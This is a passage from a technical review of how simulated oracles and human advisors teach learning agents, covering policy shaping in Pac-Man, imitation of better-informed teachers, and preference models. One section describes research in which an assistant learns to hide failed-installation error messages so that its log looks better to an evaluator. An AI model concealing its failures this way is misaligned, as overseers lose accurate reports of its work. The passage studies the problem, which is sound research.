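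To build the oracle, the experimenters ran Q-learning until it produced one policy that always won. The oracle approved a move if this policy would have made it and criticised any other move. It gave no feedback on moves that had not come up during Q-learning.

A learner based on Griffith and colleagues' policy-shaping method then received one advisor's labels and played 1,000 games. It treated every advisor, including the oracle, as right 70 per cent of the time. On these boards the learner eventually finds the best policy whichever labels it receives, so Cederborg and colleagues compared the average score over all 1,000 games, which mostly reflects how fast it learned.

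| Source of the feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, open instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

The oracle's feedback added 18 points on each board. Feedback from people with open instructions added 36 points on the first board and 59 on the second, which is 2.0 and 3.3 times the oracle's gain.

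Cederborg and colleagues examined the oracle's labels and found clearly bad feedback in a number of states, where the oracle had criticised moves from another winning strategy. The labels still helped because they were right in the most dangerous positions, where only one move escapes the ghost. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people did better because they approved of several good strategies.

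### How criticism of a good route does harm

Suppose Pac-Man is at a junction with three possible moves. Left and right both lead to a win in the same number of steps, and up leads into the ghost. The oracle's policy is to go left. An untrained learner chooses each move with probability one third, so it has a 67 per cent chance of making a winning move.

Now suppose the player in the video goes right at this junction three times, and the oracle criticises the move each time. With an assumed accuracy of 0.7, the policy-shaping formula puts the chance that right is a good move at 0.07. Left and up stay at 0.5 because the video never shows them. Rescaled to add up to 1, the probabilities are 7 per cent for right and 47 per cent each for left and up. The chance of a winning move falls to 53 per cent, lower than with no advice. If a person approves the same three moves instead, the chance is 74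 per cent.

The table shows the chance of a winning move when the video contains different moves, each of them three times.

| Moves in the video | Oracle that approves only left | Advisor who approves left and right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% |
| Right | 53% | 74% |
| Left and right | 67% | 79% |
| Left, right and up | 93% | 96% |

The oracle's criticism of moving right does harm because it shifts some of that move's probability to the fatal move. Once the video includes the fatal move, both advisors warn against it, and the oracle's narrow view leaves the agent only three percentage points worse off. The experimenters played much better than chance, so their videos probably contained more good moves that differed from the oracle's than fatal moves, which would have put the oracle at a particular disadvantage.

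### Twenty-six people or 780 runs

The paper gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of 462 ± 1.1 and 413 ± 4.0 for the people with open instructions. These intervals are too narrow because the calculation treats 780 runs of the learner as independent, although they come from only 26 people, with 30 runs on each person's labels.

On the first board, the scores of the 780 runs had a standard deviation of 15.4, and the published margin is

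1.96 × 15.4 / √780 ≈ 1.1.

The worst case is that the whole spread comes from differences between people. The experiment then has only 26 observations, and the margin becomes

2.06 × 15.4 / √26 ≈ 6.2,

where 2.06 replaces 1.96 because the sample is small. On the second board, where the standard deviation was 56.9, the margin grows from 4 to 23 points.

Even so, people still have an advantage over the oracle of 18 ± 6.5 points on the first board and 41 ± 24 on the second. The true margins are probably smaller, because runs without any advisor also varied (standard deviations of 11.7 and 36.6), and people cannot have caused that variation.

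The oracle's side of the comparison has a similar weakness, which recalculation can't fix. All 100 of its runs used labels from one winning policy. Another run of Q-learning might have found a different winning policy that agreed with more of the moves in the videos. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people like these volunteers teach better than this oracle, but weaker evidence about single-policy oracles in general. Testing 20 such oracles would have taken only computing time.

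Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, also found that people taught better than a single-policy oracle in Pac-Man, with ten volunteers and different learning methods. They offer the same explanation, but their experiment supports it less directly. The volunteers and the oracle guided learners during training instead of judging the same recorded moves, so they may have commented on different situations. The software also turned each suggestion into a positive value for one action and a negative value for all the others, so a volunteer who saw two good moves could approve only one at a time.

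### What silence means

In Cederborg and colleagues' experiment, people gave no feedback roughly 30 per cent of the time. To find out what this silence meant, the experimenters split the volunteers into two groups of 13 and had them judge the same moves again, with the videos mirrored so that they would look new.

One group of volunteers heard that Pac-Man would take silence as approval. They were to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better and "correct" only when they were sure the move was the best one. The other group heard that Pac-Man would take silence as disapproval. They were to press "correct" for reasonably good moves and "bad" only for serious mistakes.

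The first group's feedback was about as useful as the oracle's, while the second group's was nearly as good as feedback under the open instructions. The wording may explain this, because criticising everything short of the best move is close to the oracle's rule, and a learner that ignores silence never receives approval for moves that were merely good. Tiredness or boredom is a less likely cause, because both groups were judging the moves for the second time. However, when each person counts as one data point, the evidence for a difference between the groups is weak. In the worst case, the second group's lead is 12 ± 14 points on the first board and 39 ± 44 on the second.

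Given the same labels from the open instructions, the learner did better when it counted silence as approval, even for volunteers who had been told that silence meant disapproval.

A control test suggests that counting silence as approval helped partly because the recorded moves were better than random ones, whether or not people meant silence as approval. The experimenters made one artificial data set that called every recorded move good and another that called every move bad, and the learner did significantly better with the first. No human judgement was involved, but the learner still benefited from copying the moves. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of their result. An untrained agent makes many bad moves, so counting silence as approval could do harm if a person were watching the agent itself.

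Takeover methods often count silence as approval too, according to the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025). A more flexible approach is to learn what each advisor's silence means. *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies* (Sahni, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) describes I-SABL, an algorithm by Loftin and colleagues that infers this from the advisor's pattern of feedback. In two user studies, I-SABL outperformed two leading algorithms that ignored silence.

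### One good route or all of them

Sahni and colleagues, a group that included Cederborg, point out that the Pac-Man experiment was not designed to test why people did better. People may have approved of every winning strategy, or they may have steered the learner towards one that was easy to learn. To study the effect of such choices, Sahni and colleagues wrote oracles that treat equally good routes differently:

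- the all-policy oracle approves any optimal move;
- the single-policy oracle approves one optimal move in each state and criticises all others;
- the single-path oracle comments only on states along one route and is silent elsewhere;
- the adaptive oracle increasingly favours the optimal moves that the agent has already tried most often.

The adaptive oracle approves an optimal move with probability exp(n − n_max), where n is the number of times the agent has tried that move and n_max is the count for the optimal move it has tried most often. If the agent has tried one optimal move three times and another five times, the oracle always approves the second but approves the first only 14 per cent of the time.

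The agents moved on grids where they earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for falling into a pit. One grid had two equally short routes, one of which ran past a row of pits. Agents learned fastest from oracles that taught only the safe route, but an oracle that favoured the risky route also taught faster than the all-policy oracle. The agent's average reward was significantly below the optimum until episode 109 with the risky-route oracle and until episode 177 with the all-policy oracle. Sahni and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since an agent that concentrates on one route has less to learn.

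So approving every good route is not always the best way to teach, but it was on other grids. A larger grid without pits had 57 tiles with two optimal moves each, and therefore 2⁵⁷ optimal policies. The agent was rarely on the single-path oracle's route, so it learned slowest from that oracle. It learned slightly faster from the all-policy oracle than from any other. When agents started from random tiles on a large grid with pits, the all-policy and adaptive oracles taught best, because the agent had to know what to do everywhere. On the grid without pits, replacing a tenth of the agent's moves with random ones slowed learning from the single-path oracle further but left the order of the oracles much the same.

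In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, which used trained agents as advisors, learners collected more reward and learned faster with a broadly knowledgeable "polymath" advisor than with a specialist.

Two features of the Pac-Man experiment may have favoured people over the oracle. The ghost moves partly at random, so the learner has to handle many positions, as it does on a grid with random starting tiles. The advisors also judged recorded moves, whereas the oracles on the grids judged the agent's own moves, including its bad ones. At the junction described above, criticising a good route did little harm once the advisor had also criticised the fatal move.

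Having an all-policy oracle label the original Pac-Man videos would test this directly. If its labels were as useful as the people's, approving several strategies would be enough to explain the people's advantage. If they were less useful, people must have contributed something else.

People do not all follow the same rule. In *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies* (2016), by Sahni, Harrison and colleagues, ten graduate students gave feedback on two grids, one with pits and one with two identical routes. Afterwards, six said they had preferred the safer route on the grid with pits, and four had no preference. One student wanted the agent "to know more than one path". Nobody had a preference between the identical routes. Ten students are too few to estimate how common each strategy is, but their answers suggest that a realistic set of oracles should include more than one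 strategy.

### Why strictness helped in the taxi task

In the taxi experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents learned best from an oracle that approved only its own first choice, and they learned worse as the oracle became more lenient. This seems to contradict the Pac-Man result.

The two results may be compatible, because the taxi oracle became lenient by accepting lower-ranked actions, and a rank does not show how good an action is. The three-by-three frozen lake from earlier has its goal in the bottom right corner. On the centre tile, right and down are equally good, and an oracle that accepts the two highest-ranked moves correctly approves both. On the tile directly above the goal, only moving down is right. If driving into the edge leaves the vehicle where it is, the four moves there are worth:

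| Move | Value |
|---|---|
| Down, into the goal | 1 |
| Right, into the edge | 0.9 |
| Left | 0.81 |
| Up | 0.81 |

The second-ranked move here is to drive into the edge and stay put. The same oracle would approve it, and a learner that follows approval might keep making it. An oracle that accepts moves within 0.05 of the best value avoids this problem because it approves two moves on the centre tile but only one here.

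*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also defines leniency by value, but sets the margin by sorting the value losses of all actions and choosing a percentile as the cut-off. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* rated clips in a related way, by how close the behaviour in each came to optimal according to trained experts. Using several experts gave more reliable value estimates and covered more situations.

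The way the agents trained may also matter. The taxi oracle gave feedback throughout training, so it could criticise bad moves as well as good alternatives. The junction example suggests that an exact-match oracle loses little under those conditions. Repeating the taxi experiment with leniency defined by value would show whether ranking was the problem.

### Learners that accept more than one answer

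Single-policy oracles remained in use after the Pac-Man result. In *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), the simulated advisor has "one single preferred optimal policy" and criticises every other action. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trains an oracle policy to stand in for an expert human trainer in tasks including Pac-Man.

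The same problem can occur when the advisor is a language model. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), one language model gave feedback to another that was learning to play text-based games. The advisor favoured its own format for writing actions, so its feedback penalised the learner's different notation as if it were a mistake. The advisor's own success rate on a set of household games rose from 13.5 to 48.5 per cent when the experimenters counted actions written in its preferred format.

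Another approach is to change how the learner interprets feedback. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2025), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, address a weakness of robots that learn by copying corrections exactly, which is that training can penalise other valid actions. Their method, CLIC, treats a correction as evidence for a whole set of acceptable actions. In one version, the set is a ball around the advisor's action aʰ, with radius

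(1 − ε) × ‖aʳ − aʰ‖,

where aʳ is the robot's action and ε is between 0 and 1. A large correction therefore leaves more room for alternatives than a small one. As ε approaches 1, the ball shrinks to the advisor's exact action.

Experimenters tested CLIC on four simulated robot tasks with a scripted advisor. When the advisor's corrections were accurate, this version of CLIC succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts, compared with 96 per cent for Diffusion Policy, a leading method that copies each correction exactly. Adding random errors to the corrections revealed a difference that testing only with a perfect oracle would not have shown. CLIC's success rate fell to 93 per cent, while Diffusion Policy's fell to 34 per cent.

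However, CLIC does not fully solve the problem of several right answers. Its set always excludes the robot's own action, on the assumption that the advisor corrects only poor actions. The scripted advisor in these tests stepped in whenever the robot's action was too far from its own, so it could correct an action that would have worked just as well. CLIC would then learn to avoid that action.

Advisors can differ even when a task has only one right answer, because there are several reasonable ways to grade the wrong ones. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to score a robot's attempts at Set, a game where the player must find the only matching group of three cards on the board. For wrong selections, nine people gave credit only for including cards from the solution, seven only for satisfying more of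 the game's matching rules, and 20 for both.

Georgiou and colleagues turned each person's scoring habits into a formula and used it to train a separate neural network on ten million simulated boards. Although all the formulas came from people teaching the same task, the networks' accuracy on new boards ranged from 3 to 100 per cent, with an average of 63. The same learning method could therefore have looked useless or perfect, depending on which person the oracle was built from. One possible reason for the range is that a network can check the matching rules from the three selected cards alone, but has to solve the whole board to know which cards belong to the solution. People familiar with machine learning or who had played Set before did not produce significantly better networks.

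## Advice that rests on information the learner or a person does not have

An oracle with a sound rule can still mislead a learner if the rule uses privileged information, meaning facts that the learner can't see. Dagenais and David's vehicle had no map of the frozen lake, but the holes stayed in the same places throughout training, so it could learn where they were by falling in. If the holes had moved before every episode, the vehicle could not have learned their positions, and an oracle with the current map would have given advice that the vehicle could not reproduce by itself.

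### Two doors

Suppose a prize worth 10 points is behind one of two doors, and a coin toss before each episode decides which. The agent loses 10 points if it opens the wrong door. It can look behind the doors first for a penalty of 1 point.

An oracle that is given the prize's location opens the correct door at once and scores 10. It goes left in half of the episodes and right in the other half, so a learner that copies it without seeing the prize picks each door with a probability of 0.5. The learner's expected score is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. Looking first scores 10 − 1 = 9, but the oracle never looks because it already has the prize's location.

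This learner cannot reach the oracle's score of 10, so an agent that always looks first seems to fall 10 per cent short even though it does as well as its view allows. The oracle's advice can also do harm, although all of it is correct. An agent that had learned to look first would lose 9 points per episode if it followed the oracle's example instead.

Both problems arise because the oracle stops advising after training. If it kept advising while the agent was in use, the agent could infer from "open the left door" where the prize was and earn the full 10.

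Replacing demonstrations with praise and criticism doesn't necessarily help. An oracle that approves only its own choice criticises looking every time but criticises each door only half the time, so looking gets the worst average feedback. An oracle that approves anything within 2 points of the best action does approve of looking. But if the agent can also pause, which loses half a point and achieves nothing, the oracle values pausing at 9.5, more than looking, because it calculates values as if the agent will open the correct door afterwards. A learner that always took the action with the highest value would pause for ever.

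### Copying produces an average

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, give the general rule. Let f(s) be the part of state s that the learner sees, and π₀ the teacher's policy. A learner that copies the teacher as closely as possible ends up, after seeing o, with the policy

π(a | o) = E[π₀(a | s) | f(s) = o].

A learner that imitates a teacher who can see hidden states learns the average of the teacher's action probabilities over all the hidden states that look the same to the learner, weighted by how often each occurs in training. Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the learner's policy and the teacher's the imitation gap.

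An average of good policies can be a poor policy. In one of their examples, the goal is at one end of a corridor. The agent starts in the middle and sees only nearby tiles, but the teacher knows which end to go to. The copy moves left or right at random until it sees an end, then heads for the goal. With ten tiles on each side and a view of one tile, the teacher needs 10 moves. The best agent with the limited view walks to one end and turns back if it is the wrong one, which takes 19 moves on average. The copy takes 91 on average, because it wanders for 81 of them before it sees an end.

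A larger network would not solve this. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) points out that the highest possible agreement with a teacher depends only on how ambiguous the learner's observations are. With the two doors, that maximum is 50 per cent.

Copying a teacher can fail even when the learner needs no hidden information to succeed. In a proof in *PAST* (2026), the task is to write a string of zeros and ones that are all the same. With ten digits, a learner would always succeed by writing only zeros, but one that writes at random succeeds about 0.2 per cent of the time. The teacher knows the last digit of the learner's attempt and recommends it at every position. Following this advice would also always work. Since the learner can't predict that digit, the recommendations average out to an even split between zero and one at each position, and the learner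 keeps writing at random.

Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, derive the same average and a condition under which it does no harm. If the learner can exactly reproduce the actions of the best fully informed expert from its own observations, copying the expert leads to the best policy available to the learner. With even a small mismatch, the learner's reward can be arbitrarily low. They consider the condition unlikely to hold in practice.

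### Experiments that hide the danger from the learner

Warrington and colleagues tested this on two grids. The learner loses 2 points for each move, earns 20 for reaching the goal and loses 100 for hitting the hazard. In their frozen lake grid, the hazard is a patch of weak ice that changes place and doesn't appear in the learner's picture of the lake. In Tiger Door, the learner doesn't know which of two places holds the goal, but it can make a detour to press a button that reveals the goal's location.

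Weihs and colleagues built a similar test called Poisoned Doors. One door hides 1 point but opens only with a code that the agent has to find by trial and error. The other doors open freely. One of them, which changes each time, hides 2 points, and opening any of the rest loses the agent 2 points. The teacher always knows which door to open.

| Task | Expert with full information | Best possible with the learner's view | Learner that copied the expert |
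|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake with hidden ice | 10.66 | 4 | −26.6 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | 2 | −54 |
| Poisoned Doors | 2 | 1 | −0.59 |

The copy on the frozen lake walked straight across instead of going around. The score of −54 in Tiger Door is the average result of a 50/50 guess, because the seven moves take away 14 points, leaving 6 for a correct guess and −114 for a wrong one.

In Poisoned Doors, learning from reward alone scored 0, and mixtures of copying and reward learning reached only −0.17. A learner that starts by copying has to unlearn the habit of opening the free doors and then find the code by chance. Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, scored 1. It trains a second policy only to copy the teacher and measures the distance d between the two policies' action probabilities in each state. It then gives copying a weight of exp(−αd), where α is a constant, and gives learning from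 reward the rest. The learner therefore follows the teacher only where its own observations are enough to predict what the teacher does.

The designers chose these tasks to expose the imitation gap, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about ordinary tasks. Weihs and colleagues also tested navigation in realistic simulated buildings. When the agent had the coordinates of its destination, copying alone succeeded in 76.7 per cent of attempts and reward learning alone in 79.0 per cent. When it had to find an object of a given type, copying alone succeeded in 13.6 per cent and reward learning alone in 31.6 per cent. A likely reason is that the teacher already knows the shortest path to the object and so never demonstrates how to search for it.

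They also varied how far the teacher could see in a two-dimensional version of the corridor. Students learned an almost optimal policy from a teacher that saw as far as they did, but a much worse one from a teacher that saw only slightly further. However, the widest gaps in view did not always do the most harm.

The problem becomes dangerous in Warrington and colleagues' driving simulation, where a child runs out from behind a parked truck in half of the trials. The expert knows whether the child is there and slows down only if so. A learner with only a front camera copies the expert's average behavior, so it keeps its speed and starts to brake when the child appears, which may be too late. A careful driver with the same camera would slow down every time. Their remedy, A2D, repeatedly adjusts the expert to raise the learner's score instead of the expert's own. It reached the best limited-view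 scores on both grids and learned to avoid the collisions.

### When copying a better-informed teacher pays

Teachers with privileged information remain common because they often work. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, describes a driving system in which one agent "cheats" by seeing the exact layout of the scene, and a second agent with a camera learns from the first. This succeeds because the second agent can infer that layout from the image.

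In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) tested when copying an expert works better than learning from reward. They trained simulated robots to walk or run using only their last few observations, while the expert saw the full state. When the robots' movements had no randomness, learners that asked the expert what to do in situations they had reached themselves did best on all three tasks, and learned faster than those using reward alone. Adding noise to the motors narrowed the gap, and at the higher noise levels learning from reward did better.

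They explain this by how well the learner can work out the hidden state. If b(s) is the probability of state s given everything the learner has seen and done, the remaining uncertainty is

1 − maxₛ b(s),

averaged over the situations the learner meets. With the two doors, it is 0.5 before looking and 0 afterwards. In a predictable world, each observation narrows down the hidden state, and the information stays useful. Random movements make old observations go out of date.

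Uncertainty about the state matters only if the expert would act differently in the possible states. An expert that acts similarly in similar states is therefore easier to copy, even if it is less suited to the task. On two tasks with a fixed level of motor noise, Song and colleagues got better learners from some experts trained at higher noise levels than from the expert trained at the task's level. The oracle that scores highest on a task can therefore be a worse teacher.

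In 2026 much of this research concerns language models that learn to reason. The teacher is often a copy of the learner that also has the solution to the problem, and it supervises the learner's answer piece by piece. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) started from failed partial answers by a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Continuing from these, the teacher reached a correct answer in 77 per cent of cases and the learner in 37 per cent. When an unrelated text replaced the solution, the teacher succeeded in only 32 per cent, so its advantage came from the solution. Because the learner can't see the solution, a learner that imitates the teacher as well as possible again matches only the teacher's average.

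Even knowing the solution does not reliably improve a teacher's guidance. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested whether this knowledge helps a model select better ways to continue after an error. With it, the success rate rose reliably, by 5.7 percentage points, for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The rate rose by 0.7 points for a model with 4 billion and fell by 1.2 points for one with 8 billion, but neither change was reliable.

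*One Symptom, Three Levers* reports relative losses of up to 17 per cent in models that reason at length, and notes that a teacher that already knows the answer stops hesitating. Hesitating and checking may do for these models what looking first does for the agent at the two doors. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) makes the same point about image questions, where the teacher gets a crop of the relevant region and so "never demonstrates how to look", though the learner must choose where to look.

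### People judge what they can see

Human advisors sometimes have information the learner lacks. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) warns that people who operate a robot while standing near it see things its cameras miss, and act on them. The robot then learns from decisions based on things its images don't show.

In tests with simulated oracles, the oracle usually has more information than a person would. It reads the true state from the simulator, while a person would watch a video. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a case in which people judged videos of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people approved because it looked like a grasp. An oracle with access to the positions of the hand and ball could have avoided this mistake, so a test with that oracle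 would not have revealed the problem.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what a learner does with such feedback. Their evaluator sees only some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares attempts by their expected reward under that belief. If a standard preference learner gets unlimited comparisons of this kind, it maximises

G_obs(s) = E[G(s′) | the evaluator's belief after seeing o(s)],

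where s is now a whole attempt, o(s) is what the evaluator sees of it, s′ is an attempt that the evaluator thinks may have happened, and G is the true total reward. The learner is therefore optimising how good its attempts look.

Lang and colleagues prove that when this leads the learner away from the truly best policy, the resulting policy has at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better because it makes the evaluator overestimate it more. In overjustification, the policy gives up real reward and makes the evaluator underestimate it less. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

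One of their examples is an assistant that installs software. Installing graphics drivers earns 1 point. The assistant can then try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards, which adds 10 points if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The assistant can also suppress the error message, in which case a failure subtracts 6 instead. The evaluator reads only the log, where a hidden failure looks the same as stopping after the drivers. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time and the evaluator considers the two explanations of such a log equally likely.

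| Policy | True value | Value as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The learner will hide errors. An oracle that saw the true state would have preferred the honest installation, so testing with that oracle would have made the same learning method look safe.

More suspicion helps in this case. If the evaluator thought a hidden failure more than 5/6 likely, the learner would log its errors. But suspicion can also lead the learner to a worse choice. If the installation works only one time in ten, the best policy is to stop after the drivers. An evaluator who is 90 per cent sure that the resulting log hides a failure values stopping at −4.4. The learner then tries the installation openly, at a true value of −2.5, because the evaluator rates a visible failure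 above a log that seems to hide one.

The evaluators in this work are formulas, not people, so the result shows how partial observation can corrupt feedback, but not how often it does so in practice. When Lang and colleagues also gave the learner a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs, it learned the best policy in three of four test cases, but it still hid errors in the case in the table. A successful installation there looks the same with or without the suppression command, so the feedback can't show how the evaluator would value each.

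Later work extends both the problem and the remedy. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes interpreting feedback as a judgment of what the person believes the system did, but concedes that nobody can specify those beliefs precisely. *RLHS* (2025) argues that the same problem arises when people can see everything but can't predict the consequences, and proposes collecting feedback in hindsight, after simulating those consequences.

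### Giving the oracle the right view

An oracle restricted to the learner's view measures the best score the agent could achieve alone after training. This separates two losses that a fully informed oracle mixes together. In Tiger Door, the expert scores 6 and the agent that copies it scores −54. Of that 60-point gap, 4 points come from not seeing the goal and 56 come from copying advice that doesn't suit the learner's view.

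Finding the best policy under a limited view is computationally intractable in the worst case, as Song and colleagues note, so researchers usually approximate it. *RAIL* (2026) trains the teacher to act only on information that the learner can recover from its own observations. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) likewise hides private facts, such as the goal's location, from the teacher. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) starts from a partly informed teacher and adds the fully informed teacher's corrections, scaled by a constant λ. The learner copies the partly informed teacher when λ = 0 and the fully informed teacher when λ = 1.

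Full information can also be used to score the learner's actions rather than to show it what to do. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) does this for robots that must move to see. The score uses the hidden state but assumes the robot will continue with its own limited-view policy. This solves the problem of the useless pause, because for a learner that guesses unless it has looked, pausing is worth −0.5 and looking is worth 9.

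An oracle can instead be limited to the video, log or map that the human advisor sees. It then measures how good guidance could be from a person who makes no mistakes with that information. Researchers can compare it with the fully informed oracle to measure the effect of what people can't see, and with real people to measure the effect of slips, delays and differences in judgement. Lang and colleagues' evaluator is an oracle of this kind, and the cooperating advisors on the frozen lake, whose certainty fell with distance, partly resembled one. Such an oracle is difficult to design because the experimenter must also decide what a person would infer from a partial view, which only a study with people can check. Simulated advisors should keep some private knowledge, as when a language model plays a user whose goal the agent has to discover.

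Restricting the view of real people can improve their teaching. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025), people steered a robot arm to insert pegs into matching holes. Some saw the hole in the camera image, while others had its shape masked and had to search for the fit. The robot always learned from the unmasked images. After training on two shapes, robots that copied people with the full view inserted two new shapes in 20 and 17 per cent of attempts. Robots that copied people with the masked view succeeded in 100 and 96 per cent, apparently because searching works for any shape. Replacing the mask with heavy image noise hid too much and lowered success, to 58 per cent for the people and to 21 and 54 per cent for the robots on the new shapes.

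Since each view answers a different question, an evaluation should report the ceilings side by side:

| What the oracle sees | What its result measures | Two doors |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | The best score for an agent that knows the hidden facts | 10 |
| What the learner sees | The best score for the agent alone | 9 |
| What the person sees | The best result of guidance from a person who makes no mistakes with that view | Depends on the person's view |

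For the last row, suppose a glimpse of the prize lets the person name the correct door 80 per cent of the time. Following the tip is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, which is less than looking first is worth, so an oracle with the same glimpse should advise the agent to look. Naming a door would be better only if the glimpse were right more than 95 per cent of the time.

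## When the oracle shares its reward or its model of human choice with the learner

An oracle with only the information a human advisor would have can still make a test too easy if it has too much in common with the learner or with the final score. In most tests of preference learning with an oracle, as in B-Pref, the true reward both produces the oracle's answers and scores the agent. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes this design explicitly. During training, the true reward stays hidden from the learner, which has to fit its own reward function to the oracle's answers.

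This test is circular because the true reward determines both the oracle's answers and the agent's score. A high score shows that the learner can recover that reward from the oracle's answers, but not that people's answers would express the same reward. Suppose the true reward increases with a walking robot's speed. The oracle prefers the faster clip, the agent learns to run, and its speed determines its score. If people watching the clips would have preferred a steadier gait, the experiment would not show it.

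### The same formula on both sides

The oracle and the learner can also share a model of human choice. To learn from comparisons, a learner has to assume how a person with a given reward in mind would choose between two clips. The usual assumption is the formula behind the B-Pref teachers, called the Boltzmann formula or, for pairs, the Bradley–Terry model. In a shorter form, it is

P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R₁ − R₂))).

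As before, R₁ and R₂ are the clips' total rewards and β sets the advisor's reliability. The learner searches for the reward function r̂ that makes the recorded answers most probable, which means minimising

loss = −Σ log P(recorded answer | r̂).

Experimenters often draw the oracle's answers from this formula too, so the learner's assumption about its advisor is true by construction. The learner can then work out how much better one clip is from how often the oracle picks it. With β = 1, the difference is 1 point if the oracle picks the better clip 73 per cent of the time, and 2 points if it does so 88 per cent of the time.

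An advisor who errs in another way can mislead this learner. Suppose an agent can choose a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that wins 2 points with a probability of 0.4 and loses 1 point otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, so the agent should take it. The advisor never judges the gamble itself but compares clips of the three outcomes, seeing each pair equally often. One advisor is an oracle that follows the formula with β = 1. The other is a person who picks the better clip nine times out of ten, whatever the pair, like B-Pref's Mistake teacher. With unlimited answers, the learner arrives at these rewards:

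| | Boltzmann oracle | Person who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the win to the safe option | 88% | 90% |
| Prefers the safe option to the loss | 73% | 90% |
| Prefers the win to the loss | 95% | 90% |
| Fitted reward for the win | 2 | 1.63 |
| Fitted reward for the loss | −1 | −1.63 |
| Fitted value of the gamble | 0.2 | −0.33 |

The person is right more often than the oracle on average, yet the learner given the person's answers refuses the gamble. The learner infers the size of each difference between options from the error rate, but the person's error rate does not depend on that size. The learner therefore places the win and the loss equally far from the safe option.

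Removing the oracle's errors altogether would make it worse at teaching the learner which gambles to take. Knox and colleagues describe an even-odds gamble in which a loss subtracts 10 points. An advisor who compares outcomes without error prefers the win to the safe option and the safe option to the loss, whether the win adds 11 points or 9. The gamble is better than the safe option if the win adds 11 points and worse if it adds 9, so the learner can't tell from these answers whether to take it.

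Some preferences fit no reward function. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four possible answers to a question, in which answer b usually beats d, d usually beats c, and c usually beats b. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The example divides the answers into two kinds. By one measure, the preferences favour the first kind, but the best-fitting scores are lower on average for that kind. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that such a reversal is possible. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, note that real comparisons may violate the Bradley–Terry model and that it is still unclear what learners recover when they do.

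### Regret instead of summed reward

Knox and colleagues question a different part of the formula, the assumption that people compare the rewards collected during the clips. They propose that people compare regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best possible. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip σ is

regret(σ) = V\*(s_start) − (Σₜ rₜ + V\*(s_end)).

A clip's regret is the most the agent could have earned from the clip's first state, minus the sum of what it earned during the clip and the most it can still earn afterwards. A clip of only optimal moves has a regret of 0. The choice formula stays the same, except that regret(σ²) − regret(σ¹) replaces R₁ − R₂.

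The two versions give different results even in simple cases. In one of the paper's examples, the agent loses 1 point per move until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two moves towards the goal and another shows two moves away from it. Both add up to −2, so an oracle that compares sums rates them equally. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, because the agent wastes two moves and needs two more to undo them. In another example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall but ends before the crash, while a second clip shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum, but the second has the lower regret.

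Regret also ranks the three clips on the small frozen lake correctly, which summed reward could not do at any clip length. After a single move from the centre tile, the discounted regret is 0 for the direct route, 0.17 for the detour and 0.9 for the hole. But an oracle needs V\* to calculate regret, and getting V\* means solving the task first.

To find out which version describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online for a delivery task on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with small penalties and bonuses along the way. Participants learned these values as amounts of money, drove the van themselves, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded participants who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

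On preferences held out from fitting, the average loss was 0.57 with regret and 0.62 with summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret fitted the preferences better, but neither fitted them very well. The losses correspond to giving each recorded answer a probability of about 57 per cent with regret and 54 per cent with summed reward. Answers of "same" counted as half a vote for each clip, which limits how low the loss can go.

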